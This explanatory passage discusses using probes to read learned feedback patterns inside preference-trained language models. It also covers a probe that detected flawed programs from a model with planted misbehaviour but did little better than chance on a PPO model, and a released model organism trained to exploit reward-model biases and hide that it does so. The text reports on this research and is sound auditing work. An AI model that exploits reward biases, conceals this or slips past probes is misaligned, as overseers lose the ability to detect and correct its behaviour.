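Behavioural tests cover only the cases their designers thought to include, which is one reason to look inside the network. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues define a learned feedback pattern as a change in a model's internal activity that comes from training and improves its performance on the training objective. They take sets of three similar texts, such as reviews that call a film great, okay or awful, and measure how far the model's activity on the positive and negative versions differs from its activity on the neutral one. They then train a probe,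 a simple statistical model, to estimate the feedback implicit in this activity. They compare the estimates with the true reward to gauge how accurately the language model has learned it.

One of their tasks also offers a way to distinguish between similar rules. Its reward added up sentiment scores for individual words, so a review that called a film "hardly great" would get credit for "great". Sentences like this would show whether a model had learned to be positive or just to use positive words. The probe would also have to be run on the same model before preference training, as a control, because language models can already distinguish praise from criticism.

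Probes can fail on the cases that matter most. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at detecting flawed programs from a model with planted misbehaviour. It did little better than chance on their own PPO model, possibly because a model can learn to write convincing programs without any internal signal that a particular program is wrong.

It makes sense to test a probe first on a model whose rule is already known. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one for this purpose in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it does so. Success on this model would be encouraging, but a planted rule may be easier to detect than one that emerges from ordinary preference training. Even if a probe finds a signal for truth, that shows only that the information is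 present. To show that the model acts on it, researchers would have to alter the signal and see whether the model's choices between true and false answers change.
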